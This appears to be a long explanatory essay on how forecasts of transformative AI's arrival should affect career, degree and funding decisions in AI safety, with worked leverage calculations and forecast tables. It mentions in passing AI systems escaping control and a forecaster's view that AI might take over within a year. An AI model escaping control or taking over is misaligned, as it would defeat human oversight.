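The five years may also be too short. Ord values his earlier book, *The Precipice*, largely because many people who now work on the biggest risks told him it had inspired them, and such readers need time to train after reading it. If a book takes ten years to have most of its effect, interpolating between Ord's figures suggests about a 41% chance that AI arrives first. The book would then keep 59% of its value and would have to be 1.7 times as good as the alternative, before allowing for neglect.

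Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for timelines. He reasoned that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. This is plausible for someone with an unusual talent or opportunity, but he had no data on how large the gap usually is. A graduate choosing between two ordinary jobs probably can't count on one being 2.5 times better than the other.

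Ord's other examples are impressive, but they are all successes. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. Most new organisations don't grow like this, and on Ord's own forecast a new one has a less than even chance of getting 17 years. A founder starting one now should ask what it could achieve in its first five years.

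### Greenblatt's reply

In response to the Forethought essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thought that most people in the field, or at least most of its best people, should focus on early AI. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

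Greenblatt thought early AI offered more leverage for several reasons besides neglect. People can aim their work more accurately at a world that has changed less. Early AI is also more dangerous, and he thinks most work does more good in more dangerous worlds, though he said this depended on his views about how high the risk is. The S-curve supports this claim as long as the risk from early AI is not far above 50%. He also expected people to think better about nearby, concrete problems than about distant, abstract ones. He offered no evidence for this, and urgency can also make people think worse.

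Greenblatt expected most work aimed at early AI to remain useful, and to do little harm, if AI came late. A reader was sceptical, because companies such as Anthropic have used similar reasoning to justify building more powerful AI. They argue that AI may come soon, so a company that cares about safety should be among the leaders. Another reader answered that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for employees of AI companies, who in this reader's view can't change what their companies do. The first reader replied that the advice also affects people who support or fund those companies in the hope of reducing risk.

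The objection Greenblatt took most seriously concerned work on improving the future. If such work should make up a large share of the field's effort and has more leverage when AI comes late, then many people should plan for later dates. He rejected both premises at the time but was very unsure about them.

Greenblatt and Ord both recommend giving extra weight to early AI, and both think that people who prepare for it should avoid actions that would do damage if it comes late. Much of their remaining disagreement could come from how likely they think AI is within five years. Ord gives it a 20% chance, so early work needs more than four times the leverage of late work to deserve most of the attention. Greenblatt gives it 50%, so early work needs no advantage. Someone who trusts them equally and averages their forecasts gets 35%, and early work then needs about 1.9 times the leverage of late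 work.

Suppose Greenblatt, Ord and someone who averages their forecasts all think early work reduces the risk of takeover three times as much as late work. Dividing by MacAskill's 1.54, because the future might be better if AI arrives later, leaves early work with about 1.9 times the leverage of late work. Greenblatt should then clearly favour planning for early AI, Ord should favour planning for late AI, and the person who averages their forecasts has almost no reason to prefer either.

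Some of the gap may come from different definitions. Greenblatt was forecasting full automation of AI research, which could come before the civilisation-wide changes that Ord had in mind. If Ord expected those changes to come two years after automation, his 20% for transformative AI within five years would correspond to a 20% chance of automated research within three, which isn't far from Greenblatt's 25% within two and a half. Before averaging two forecasts, people should check that both are about the same event.

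### Deferring to other forecasters

Ord advises people to give weight to forecasts they wouldn't have made themselves. People handle most questions this way. As *The problem of graceful deference* points out, someone can become an expert on a few questions that matter to them, but not on most of them.

There is also some evidence that groups of forecasters do better than individuals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held a tournament with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. On the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

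The same tournament gives reason to be cautious about AI forecasts in particular. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Taking the median forecast cancels out errors that differ between people, but not an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

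People can't simply defer to whoever forecast best, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views about long-run risks. Underestimating AI's progress on tests through 2025 also doesn't show how wrong someone will be about transformative AI, since doing well in a mathematics competition is very different from changing civilisation. Those underestimates are still a reason to give early dates a little more weight than the superforecasters did.

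Surveys of AI researchers have other problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The change could reflect real progress, or it could continue an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The wording matters even more. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, the 2023 survey gave either 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. The group believed most of these experts had not thought deeply about forecasting AI, and saw this as a reason to build its own model.

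### How independent the forecasts are

Having one's own model doesn't make a forecast stable. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of the median dates forecast by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. Some of the older figures are reconstructed from public statements.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
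|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | 23 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | 4 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came in 2020, when his median moved from about 2050 to 2030. Someone who based a ten-year plan on either author's forecast would have seen that forecast change by several years before the plan was half finished.

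The two authors' medians also moved much closer together. They saw the same AI progress and worked on the same models, so one would hope for some convergence. But Lifland attributes part of a three-year change in 2024 to spending time around people who expected AI sooner. This might reflect a reasonable response to what those people knew, or social pressure, and an outsider can't tell from the two medians how much each contributed.

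In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people throughout the field were treating each other's dates as independent opinions when all of them might come from the same ten or so forecasters, which would make everyone too confident. In a survey the same month, 91 users of two online forums said whose timelines they relied on, and the most common answers were themselves and Cotra. This only partly fits Clarke's suspicion, although people who rely on themselves may have formed their views by reading Cotra.

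Suppose a newcomer starts with a 20% credence in early AI (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks that each independent expert who expects early AI should double those odds. After hearing five such experts, she has odds of 8 to 1, or a credence of 89%. If four of them were only repeating the fifth, she should have doubled the odds only once, which gives 33%. At 89% she would favour work aimed at early AI even if work aimed at late AI had several times the leverage, but at 33% she would favour it only if it had more than twice the leverage of the late work.

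Greenblatt tries to avoid this problem by stating probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that other people don't count the same opinions twice. When he takes other experts into account, his forecast is slightly wider and has a somewhat later median. He doesn't think the difference matters much, partly because deferring also raises his probability of very early AI. He admits that he can't fully separate the two views, since his own comes from talking to many people. He also says that the arguments for his forecast are not clear-cut and that experts have not reached a consensus.

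Other problems with deferring appear only when someone has to act. Benson-Tilsen argued in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that a person who adopts a conclusion without learning the reasons for it can't tell how new evidence should change it. A student who copies a forecast of 2030 from someone she admires won't know whether a new model that writes excellent software should change the date, because she doesn't know what the date was based on. People who copy the same source will also tend to make the same plans, leaving other good ones untried.

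*why should i have opinions about ai timelines*, a March 2026 post, describes how its writer once half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. This is much worse than averaging the forecasts, because it throws away most of the information and rules out plans that would work fairly well across several possible dates. The writer later decided that choosing whom to trust already takes judgement, since trusting superforecasters means valuing their past accuracy and trusting company leaders means valuing their inside information. The post recommends learning enough about the arguments to defer sensibly.

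For most researchers, the best compromise seems to be to start from a mixture of several forecasts made in different ways, and move away from it where they have a reason they can explain. They don't need a complete model of AI progress, but they should know what evidence would change their minds. Someone whose job is to advise others on timelines has to do more of the analysis herself, because her forecast is useful only if it adds something to those they have already seen.

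### Planning for the 30th percentile

Most people won't consider a whole probability distribution in every decision. Delaney's rule gives them a shortcut, which is to plan for the 30th percentile, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

The break-even formula gives the advantage for early work that the rule implies. Suppose the planning date should have half the total weight (probability times leverage) before it and half after. If 30% of the probability lies before that date, earlier arrival must have 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the leverage of later arrival. Someone who thinks the ratio is 1.5 should use the 40th percentile, and someone who thinks it is 5 should use the 17th. Delaney's percentile therefore fits the modest 2026 estimates of leverage better than the ratio of 15 that the Oxford medians implied in 2015.

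The rule gives different dates to people with different forecasts. Greenblatt's figures put the 30th percentile for automated AI research at about spring 2029, three years after he wrote. Interpolating between Ord's 20% date and his median puts the 30th percentile for transformative AI at about 2033. A five-year project started in spring 2026 would finish before the second date but not the first.

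A single planning date also hides the range of possible dates, which is what Ord most wanted people to remember. Using the 30th percentile as a deadline would make a project that would finish a year after that date look worthless, although there is nearly a 70% chance that it would still be in time. The date is most useful for setting priorities, such as which skills to learn first. For a decision as large as whether to take a doctorate, the full distribution is a better guide.

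Delaney also thought the date should depend on the person and the subject. In his view, people at leading AI companies or in important government jobs should concentrate on very early AI. Work on a company's internal rules can have an effect very quickly, while he thought domestic policy in China and middle-sized powers mattered more on medium and long timelines.

### When a different forecast changes the decision

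A commenter in the online discussion *whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* thought it hardly matters whether a forecaster's median is 2030 or 2032, because moving the median by two years changes the chance of AI by any given date by only a few percentage points.

That is true only of very wide forecasts. Between five and twelve years ahead, Ord's probability rises by about 4 percentage points a year, so a two-year shift changes it by about 9 points. Kokotajlo's January forecast is narrower, and rises by about 12 points a year around its median. Two weeks after Ord's essay, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median earlier by about a year and a half. If the whole curve moved by the same amount, the chance of such AI before the end of the current presidential term rose from 28% to about 45%, and the break-even leverage fell from 2.6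 to 1.2.

Greenblatt has argued that moderate differences between forecasts rarely change what people should do, unless they concern the chance of AI within about three years. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, citing funders who turned down reproductive genetics because they expected AI to arrive too soon. He had spoken to more than five people connected with funding, and all of them gave this reason. He hopes that this research could eventually produce people intelligent enough to make AI safe.

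How much the forecast matters depends on how long a project takes. The table shows the chance that a project starting in March 2026 finishes before AI arrives, under Ord's forecast and under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discussed. The 20-year figure for Ord is an interpolation.

| Length of the project | Ord | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | over 90% | about 90% | about 1 |
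| 5 years | 80% | about 50% | 1.6 |
| 20 years | about 40% | between 10% and 24% | 2 to 4 |

Greenblatt is therefore right about most short projects, which finish in time on either forecast. Someone choosing between two six-month research projects can ignore the disagreement. But the disagreement can change the value of a twenty-year project by up to a factor of four, so Benson-Tilsen is right that the funders' forecasts should affect their decision.

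Even a funder who agrees with Kokotajlo shouldn't refuse every slow project. On his forecast, a 20-year project is worth funding if it would otherwise be about four to ten times as valuable as the alternative. That is demanding, but some projects may qualify. On Ord's forecast, the project would need to be only 2.5 times as valuable, before allowing for neglect.

Benson-Tilsen also pointed out that funders can make a collective mistake even when they all have the right forecast. Suppose five funders have $10 million each and agree that late AI deserves 20% of the weight. If each funds only its top-ranked projects, work on early AI gets all $50 million and work on late AI gets nothing. With logarithmic returns, work on late AI should get $10 million. One of the five could spend its whole budget on slow projects without disagreeing with the others about when AI will arrive.

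A case for funding projects that need twenty years would not settle whether reproductive genetics should be one of them. One critic thought that more intelligent people might build dangerous AI faster, and a funder who finds this convincing has a good reason to refuse whatever the forecast. But a funder whose only objection is that the work would take too long should be able to give a probability that it would finish in time, and should check whether anyone else is funding projects that slow.

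## Mid-2026: a worked choice between study and immediate work

Many people entering the field have to decide whether to take on a slow project, a degree, before starting work. In June 2026 Levin, who works on US public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, worked through one such choice in *Timelines to what*. In the example, someone can take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or start an entry-level policy job straight away. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV would matter more. Otherwise, a year of her work does the same amount of good whenever she does it.

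Suppose she expects transformative AI at the end of 2033 and counts only the work she does before then. If she takes the job, she gets seven years. If she studies first, she gets five years worth 1.4 each, which also makes seven, so the plans tie.

The tie between the two plans depends on the single arrival date assumed. The table shows the value of each plan for several arrival dates, measured in years of work without the degree.

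| AI arrives at the end of | Start work now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 0 |
| 2030 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2033 | 7 | 7 |
| 2036 or later | 10 | 11.2 |

By studying, she can lose at most two years of work and gain at most 1.2. If she gives a 40% chance to AI arriving at the end of 2028 and a 60% chance to it arriving after 2036, her expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 years and her expected gain is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so she should take the job. Planning around her median alone would favor studying, because it falls after 2036. When Levin spread the arrival date over four-year periods in his own example, the degree was only slightly better than immediate work.

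### When people make the decisions that matter

Levin's main proposal is to ask when governments, companies and others will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much of the total importance falls in each period, instead of counting down to AI's arrival. They have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Someone still working when AI arrives may therefore have some of their most useful years ahead.

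Levin had suggested this definition a year earlier, in a reply to Elmore (2025) in *Enough about AI timelines*. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thought people spent too much time on forecasts and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth following. Levin answered that some choices do depend on the dates. His examples included whether the current US administration will make the key decisions, whether those making them will remember what anyone said in 2025, and whether going to graduate school means missing those decisions.

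The idea also has a forerunner in Kokotajlo's essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people should plan their careers around the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before an AI is in control. For example, a dangerous system might still be contained, but if nobody knows how to make it safe and rival developers are about to build their own, it may already be too late to persuade them to stop.

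A critic of the essay objected that a point of no return depends on the means of intervening. For example, it may be too late to negotiate a treaty but not too late to change a company's security rules. Levin's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it spreads importance over many years, but the objection applies again when he adds leverage.

Kokotajlo's argument moves the important date earlier than AI's arrival, which counts against the degree. The figures Levin uses move it later. They come from a conversation with Greenblatt, whose forecasts for automated AI research Levin roughly shares. Greenblatt endorsed something like the following shares of decision importance:

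- before 2029: 15%
- 2029 to 2032: 25%
- 2033 to 2036: 20%
- after 2036: 40%

On these figures, half of the importance falls after about the end of 2034, nearly four years after Greenblatt's median date for automated research, March 2031.

If she studies, she misses the decisions made before 2029 and loses 15 points. She is then 40% more effective during the next two periods, which gains her 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18 points. The last 40 points don't affect the choice, because by then the degree makes no difference. Studying is therefore better by 3 points.

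The degree wins narrowly. If Greenblatt had put 20% before 2029 and 35% after 2036, it would have lost by 20 to 18. His forecasts can easily move that much. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" when Redwood Research published a forecast in which he nearly doubled the chance of automated research by the end of 2028. Even if his forecast stays the same, the degree loses if it makes her less than a third more effective, or if its benefit runs out before about the middle of 2035.

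### Adding leverage

One more policy worker may have little effect on even an important decision, so Levin multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. He accepts Greenblatt's reasons for thinking that work does more good if AI comes early, and weights work before 2029 at 3, work in the next two periods at 1, and work after 2036 at 1/3.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
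|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Levin calls the last column a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The degree now loses about 44 points and gains 0.4 × (24 + 19), or about 17, so the choice is no longer close and she should take the job.

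The decision depends on the weight of 3 given to work before 2029. Before rescaling, the degree loses 15 points times this early weight and gains 18, so the two plans tie when the early weight is 18/15 = 1.2. If work before 2029 has even a quarter more leverage than work in the following eight years, she should start now. The weight on the period after 2036 changes the percentages in the last column but not the decision.

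Levin doesn't claim to know that the right weight is above 1.2. He got his weights by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. He says the weights may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for a higher ratio about as good as those for a lower one.

Other estimates of leverage fall on both sides of 1.2. The moderate guesses from 2022 ranged from 5 to 32. Forethought found it plausible that experienced people have an early advantage of at least 30% to 50%. Dividing that advantage, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, by MacAskill's 1.54 or Taylor's 1.29 for the value of the future gives a leverage of 0.8 to 1.2. These estimates compare different dates, and the Forethought figures are minimums, so none of them can simply replace Levin's 3. Still, they differ enough that people who have thought carefully about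 leverage could disagree about whether she should enrol.

Levin's weight of 3 also doesn't quite match Greenblatt's shares. Levin applies it to "pre-2029 worlds", which suggests worlds where AI arrives early, while the shares are for calendar periods. If AI research is automated in September 2028, many of the resulting decisions will come in 2029 or 2030, when the field is still small and a new graduate could help with them. Suppose 10 of the 25 points for 2029 to 2032 belong to such worlds and should also get a weight of 3. The degree then gains 0.4 × 65 = 26, which is still far below 45. The degree would break even only if about 34 of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036 belonged to such worlds.

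### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one of Levin's assumptions and gives the value at which studying and starting work would be equally good. The first row changes the early weight, and the other rows keep all his weights. Where timing within a period matters, the calculations spread the period's importance evenly over its years, and they count all 15 early points as falling in 2027 and 2028.

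| Assumption | Levin's value | Value at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of work before 2029 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Decision importance before 2029, with the rest moved to after 2036 | 15% | 6% |
| Gain in effectiveness from the degree | 40% | 100% |
| Length of the degree | 2 years | about 14 months |
| Share of her normal work she can do while studying | none | 60% |
| Year the benefit ends | 2036 | no year is late enough |

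Even if the benefit lasted for ever, with no cut-off in 2036, the degree would gain only 0.4 × (45 + 13.3) = 23.3 points before rescaling, about half of what it loses. The cut-off matters much more to someone who rejects the leverage weights, because with a permanent benefit the degree would then gain 34 points and lose 15.

A degree may realistically double someone's effectiveness in certain careers, though that sounds like a lot to expect. According to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, people may need a graduate degree to reach the senior posts in the executive branch and at think tanks where they could have the most influence. If she wants one of those posts, 40% could be far too low. In the discussion of Elmore's essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought that investing in career capital, organisations or movements could give people about ten times as much leverage. He gave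 no data, and it would be optimistic to expect that much from one master's degree. The degree could also be worth less than 40% if AI systems soon do much of the analysis and memo-writing that it teaches.

The assumption that she does no useful work for two years is easier to check. A companion guide, *US Policy Master's Degrees*, estimates that more than 80% of students on Georgetown University's security studies master's work or intern during the degree, often full-time. The program's classes are all in the evening. At Harvard's Kennedy School, most students work part-time, but very few work full-time. If she could keep a policy job at 60% of her usual output, she would do as well by enrolling at Georgetown as by not studying, even if early work has three times the leverage. At half that output, studying would score 18 points and not studying 31.5.

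Unpaid work also counts. Elmore had met people who ruled out a PhD because they assumed they could have no effect until they finished it. She pointed out that students have flexible hours and plenty of other students to organise, as she had done herself at Harvard.

A one-year degree would also be better than immediate work under Levin's weights if it brought the same 40% gain, because she would be back at work for all of 2028. She would lose 22.5 points and gain 27. However, short courses leave less time for internships and meeting people, and often have a heavier workload. If the gain fell below a third, the one-year degree would also be worse than immediate work.

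A researcher making this choice in December 2026 has probably missed the January start, since applications for spring entry usually close around October. The next full-time course would run from about September 2027 to May 2029, so she could work for the first eight months of 2027 but not the first five months of 2029. Under Levin's weights, the degree would then lose her about 33 points and gain her 17, so immediate work would still score higher.

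### One set of weights for everyone

The leverage of a period depends on who is working and on what, so the weights should vary from person to person. A weight of 3 may suit someone who already advises the officials in charge of AI policy, but an entry-level employee may spend much of 2027 learning the job. If her first two years of work would achieve less than 40% of what Levin assumes, she should study, even though a more experienced person could do the most good in those years.

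The weights for policy work may also vary less across timelines than those for other work. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on almost all timelines. If he is right, a weight taken from a survey about the whole field could be too high for the person in Levin's example.

Party politics can also change the weights. One participant in the discussion of Elmore's essay said that the more likely people think transformative AI is before January 2029, the more they should lean towards Republicans if they want to specialise in influencing one party. After that, Democrats might have about an even chance of holding the presidency. Suppose someone with Republican contacts has a weight of 3 before 2029, and someone whose contacts are all Democrats has a weight of 0.5. By studying, the first person loses 45 points and the second loses 7.5, while both gain 18, so the first should take a job and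 the second should go to graduate school. The second would also graduate a few weeks before a new administration takes office.

So Levin's 44% doesn't measure how much the early period matters for everyone. His method still works if each person keeps the shares of decision importance separate from leverage and estimates the leverage of her own options. Levin doesn't think everyone should avoid a master's, and he suspects that the field's overall division of effort is close to what his weights imply, though he expects not to return to his own degree after a four-year leave of absence.

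### Working first and studying later

The person in the example could take the job in January 2027 and still study in 2029 and 2030. 80,000 Hours advises most people to work for one to three years before a policy master's, so that they can find out whether the work suits them and get into a better course. The average student on these courses is about 26 and has around three years of experience.

The table adds up the points for the three plans until the end of 2036, before rescaling.

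| Plan | Decision importance only | With Levin's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 60 | 90 |
| Study in 2027 and 2028, then work | 63 | 63 |
| Work in 2027 and 2028, study for two years, then work | 60.5 | 90.5 |

Working first is at most 2.5 points behind the best plan in either column, while studying immediately is 27.5 points behind if Levin's weights are right. Working first has a half-point advantage over never studying, which is too small to mean anything. But she doesn't have to decide about the degree until she applies, probably in 2028, and by then she will know more about how close AI is and whether her lack of a master's is holding her back. If important decisions seem imminent, she can stay in her job.

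80,000 Hours thinks urgency about AI is rarely a decisive reason for aspiring AI policy workers to skip a master's altogether. Levin's calculation is compatible with that advice, since it gives her a strong reason to be working in 2027 and 2028 but almost no reason to rule out studying afterwards. The exception to working first is someone who can't get a useful policy job without the degree. She gives up little by enrolling now, because she could otherwise spend two high-leverage years looking for work.

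## Late 2026: whether early AI is still the neglected case

Levin's worked example in June relied on forecasts of a 50% chance that automated AI research would arrive by March 2031. By November, some forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The neglect argument dates from a time when early AI seemed unlikely and few people were preparing for it. If early AI becomes the most likely case, it can deserve priority with little or no extra leverage, but it may also attract so many people that work on it loses the leverage it had.

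### A forecast for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

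This was an abrupt change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than the others did, gave even odds at the time that it would arrive before 2029.

An estimate by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

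They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up per point on an index of model abilities | July or December 2027 |
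| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several start from figures about one company. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.2, and most of these dates would be too early.

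Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

Past forecasts give some support to both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate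 to about 75%.

The condition about a deliberate slowdown matters too. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them for research, so this pause alone may not delay a superhuman AI researcher, but an industry-wide halt in development would. If someone thinks such AI is 60% likely in 2027 without a slowdown, and that a slowdown that would prevent it that year is 25% likely, her overall credence should be 45%.

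### Reasons to expect longer

Tadepalli (2026) wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* after growing less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from METR's report, whose findings he had largely confirmed in an earlier explanation. METR's evidence is about how much AI speeds up AI research, not how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that outdoes experts at everything else. That further step might require data that nobody can collect quickly. Tadepalli found this bottleneck plausible but hadn't studied it closely. He also thought that growth in the computing power available for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration.

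Ord had made a similar point to Wiblin in July, four months before these updates. He thought AI that improves itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, though he couldn't rule out it arriving within nine months. He thought even a superintelligent system trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who still has to learn how a company works and earn people's trust. It could take the system from six months to 20 years to reach the level of a senior employee, depending on the job.

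Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the slower pace of change in people and organisations will determine how fast AI transforms society. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models.

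These views are partly about different events. AI could take over most AI research in 2027 and still take another decade to change hospitals, courts and most workplaces. Researchers working on AI control need results before AI systems are powerful enough to escape control, which might be soon after AI automates AI research. People helping institutions adapt may have much longer. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so they see a kind of work as neglected, more than a particular arrival date.

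People who disagree about the date are closer on one policy question. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Ord told Wiblin that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence until society found a compelling case for lifting it. The simple weighting rule doesn't cover campaigning for either.

### How many people work on AI safety

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The total grew by about 40% a year, from 400 to 1,100, and the technical part grew by about 26% a year. Some of the growth may reflect a more thorough count. The totals also depend on who counts as a safety researcher, since counts may differ on whether to include,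 for example, company engineers who test models for dangerous abilities.

These figures are more than a year old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable count for late 2026. Total spending is even harder to establish, because the leading AI companies employ many of the researchers and don't publish complete budgets for their safety work. There also seems to be no survey of which arrival dates people in the field are working towards, so nobody can tell how many of them are preparing for early AI. Ord told Wiblin that work on short timelines was more neglected, but he gave no numbers.

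A survey would have to ask researchers what they are working on as well as when they expect AI. A researcher might expect it in two years and still be working on a project that needs ten, perhaps because a grant or a supervisor requires it.

### The 2015 formula with current numbers

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model multiplies three ratios: the probability of early AI to that of late AI, the relevance of present work to early AI compared with late AI, and the total work on late AI to that on early AI. The illustrative calculation below treats "early" as arrival before 2028 and uses the end of 2036 to represent all later dates. It keeps the 2015 median of 1.5 for the relevance ratio, though nobody has measured that ratio for dates this close.

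If the total work people have done grows at a steady rate, the ratio of the later total to the earlier one depends only on that rate and the nine years between the two dates. The ratio is 2.4 at 10% a year, 7.5 at 25% and 21 at 40%.

The table shows the value of extra work on early AI divided by the value of the same work on late AI. The 5% credence is a rough reading of Ord's spring forecast, and the other two are the ends of Lifland and colleagues' range.

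| Credence in early AI | Same total work by both dates | 10% growth a year | 25% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 17 |
| 65% | 2.8 | 6.6 | 21 | 58 |

At 65% credence in early AI, preparing for it takes priority even if it isn't neglected. The break-even leverage is about 0.54, so early work deserves equal attention even if it does only about 54% as much good as late work. Someone with this forecast doesn't need to act *as if* early AI is likely, because she already believes it is.

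If a researcher gives early AI a 35% chance, she needs early work to have some advantage over late work, but modest growth in the field is enough to provide it. If she gives early AI a 5% chance, the case for early work depends almost entirely on neglect, which is enough only if the field grows by at least about 33% a year until 2036. That would take it from McAleese's 1,100 people to about 25,000. Someone with Ord's forecast has good reason to doubt the field will grow that much, and so to give late AI most of the weight in a calculation with these dates.

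The model leaves out several important factors, including whether early AI is too dangerous for extra work to help and whether the future would be better if AI came later. Dividing the figures by MacAskill's 1.54 wouldn't change which case comes first at a 65% credence, or at 35% with 25% growth. At a 5% credence with 40% growth, the figure would fall from 1.6 to about 1.05, which is too close to 1 to tell which case comes first.

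### How much a crowd matters

If the November forecasts persuade many people to work on early AI, each of them will have less leverage there. But a higher probability of early AI also makes that work more valuable. Raising the credence from 35% to 65% multiplies the odds of early AI by about 3.4, so people would have to do 3.4 times as much work on it to cancel that increase.

A crowd can't easily do that in one year. If the field's work grows by 25% a year, 2027 will account for only a fifth of all the work done by the end of that year. If the field did twice the expected work in 2027, the total would rise by 20% and each person's leverage would fall by about a sixth. To make the total 3.4 times as large, the field would have to do about 13 times the expected work.

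This assumes that old work is still useful. If only work on the newest models counts, doubling the effort in 2027 would halve each person's leverage, and 3.4 times the usual effort would be enough. Such an increase is easier to imagine for a popular topic such as testing the latest models, where many researchers can switch projects within weeks. So a researcher who thinks early AI is likely should still ask how many people are already doing her project.

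If everyone switched to preparing for early AI, late AI could become neglected in turn, but mainly in work that can't be postponed, such as recruiting students and negotiating treaties. Ord told Wiblin that he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He wanted people to specialise in different arrival dates so that the field prepares for all of them. His volcano example now included two plans. Officials who hear that the volcano might erupt within a year need a way to evacuate the town, but they should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case they have ten years.

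### One team's change of plan

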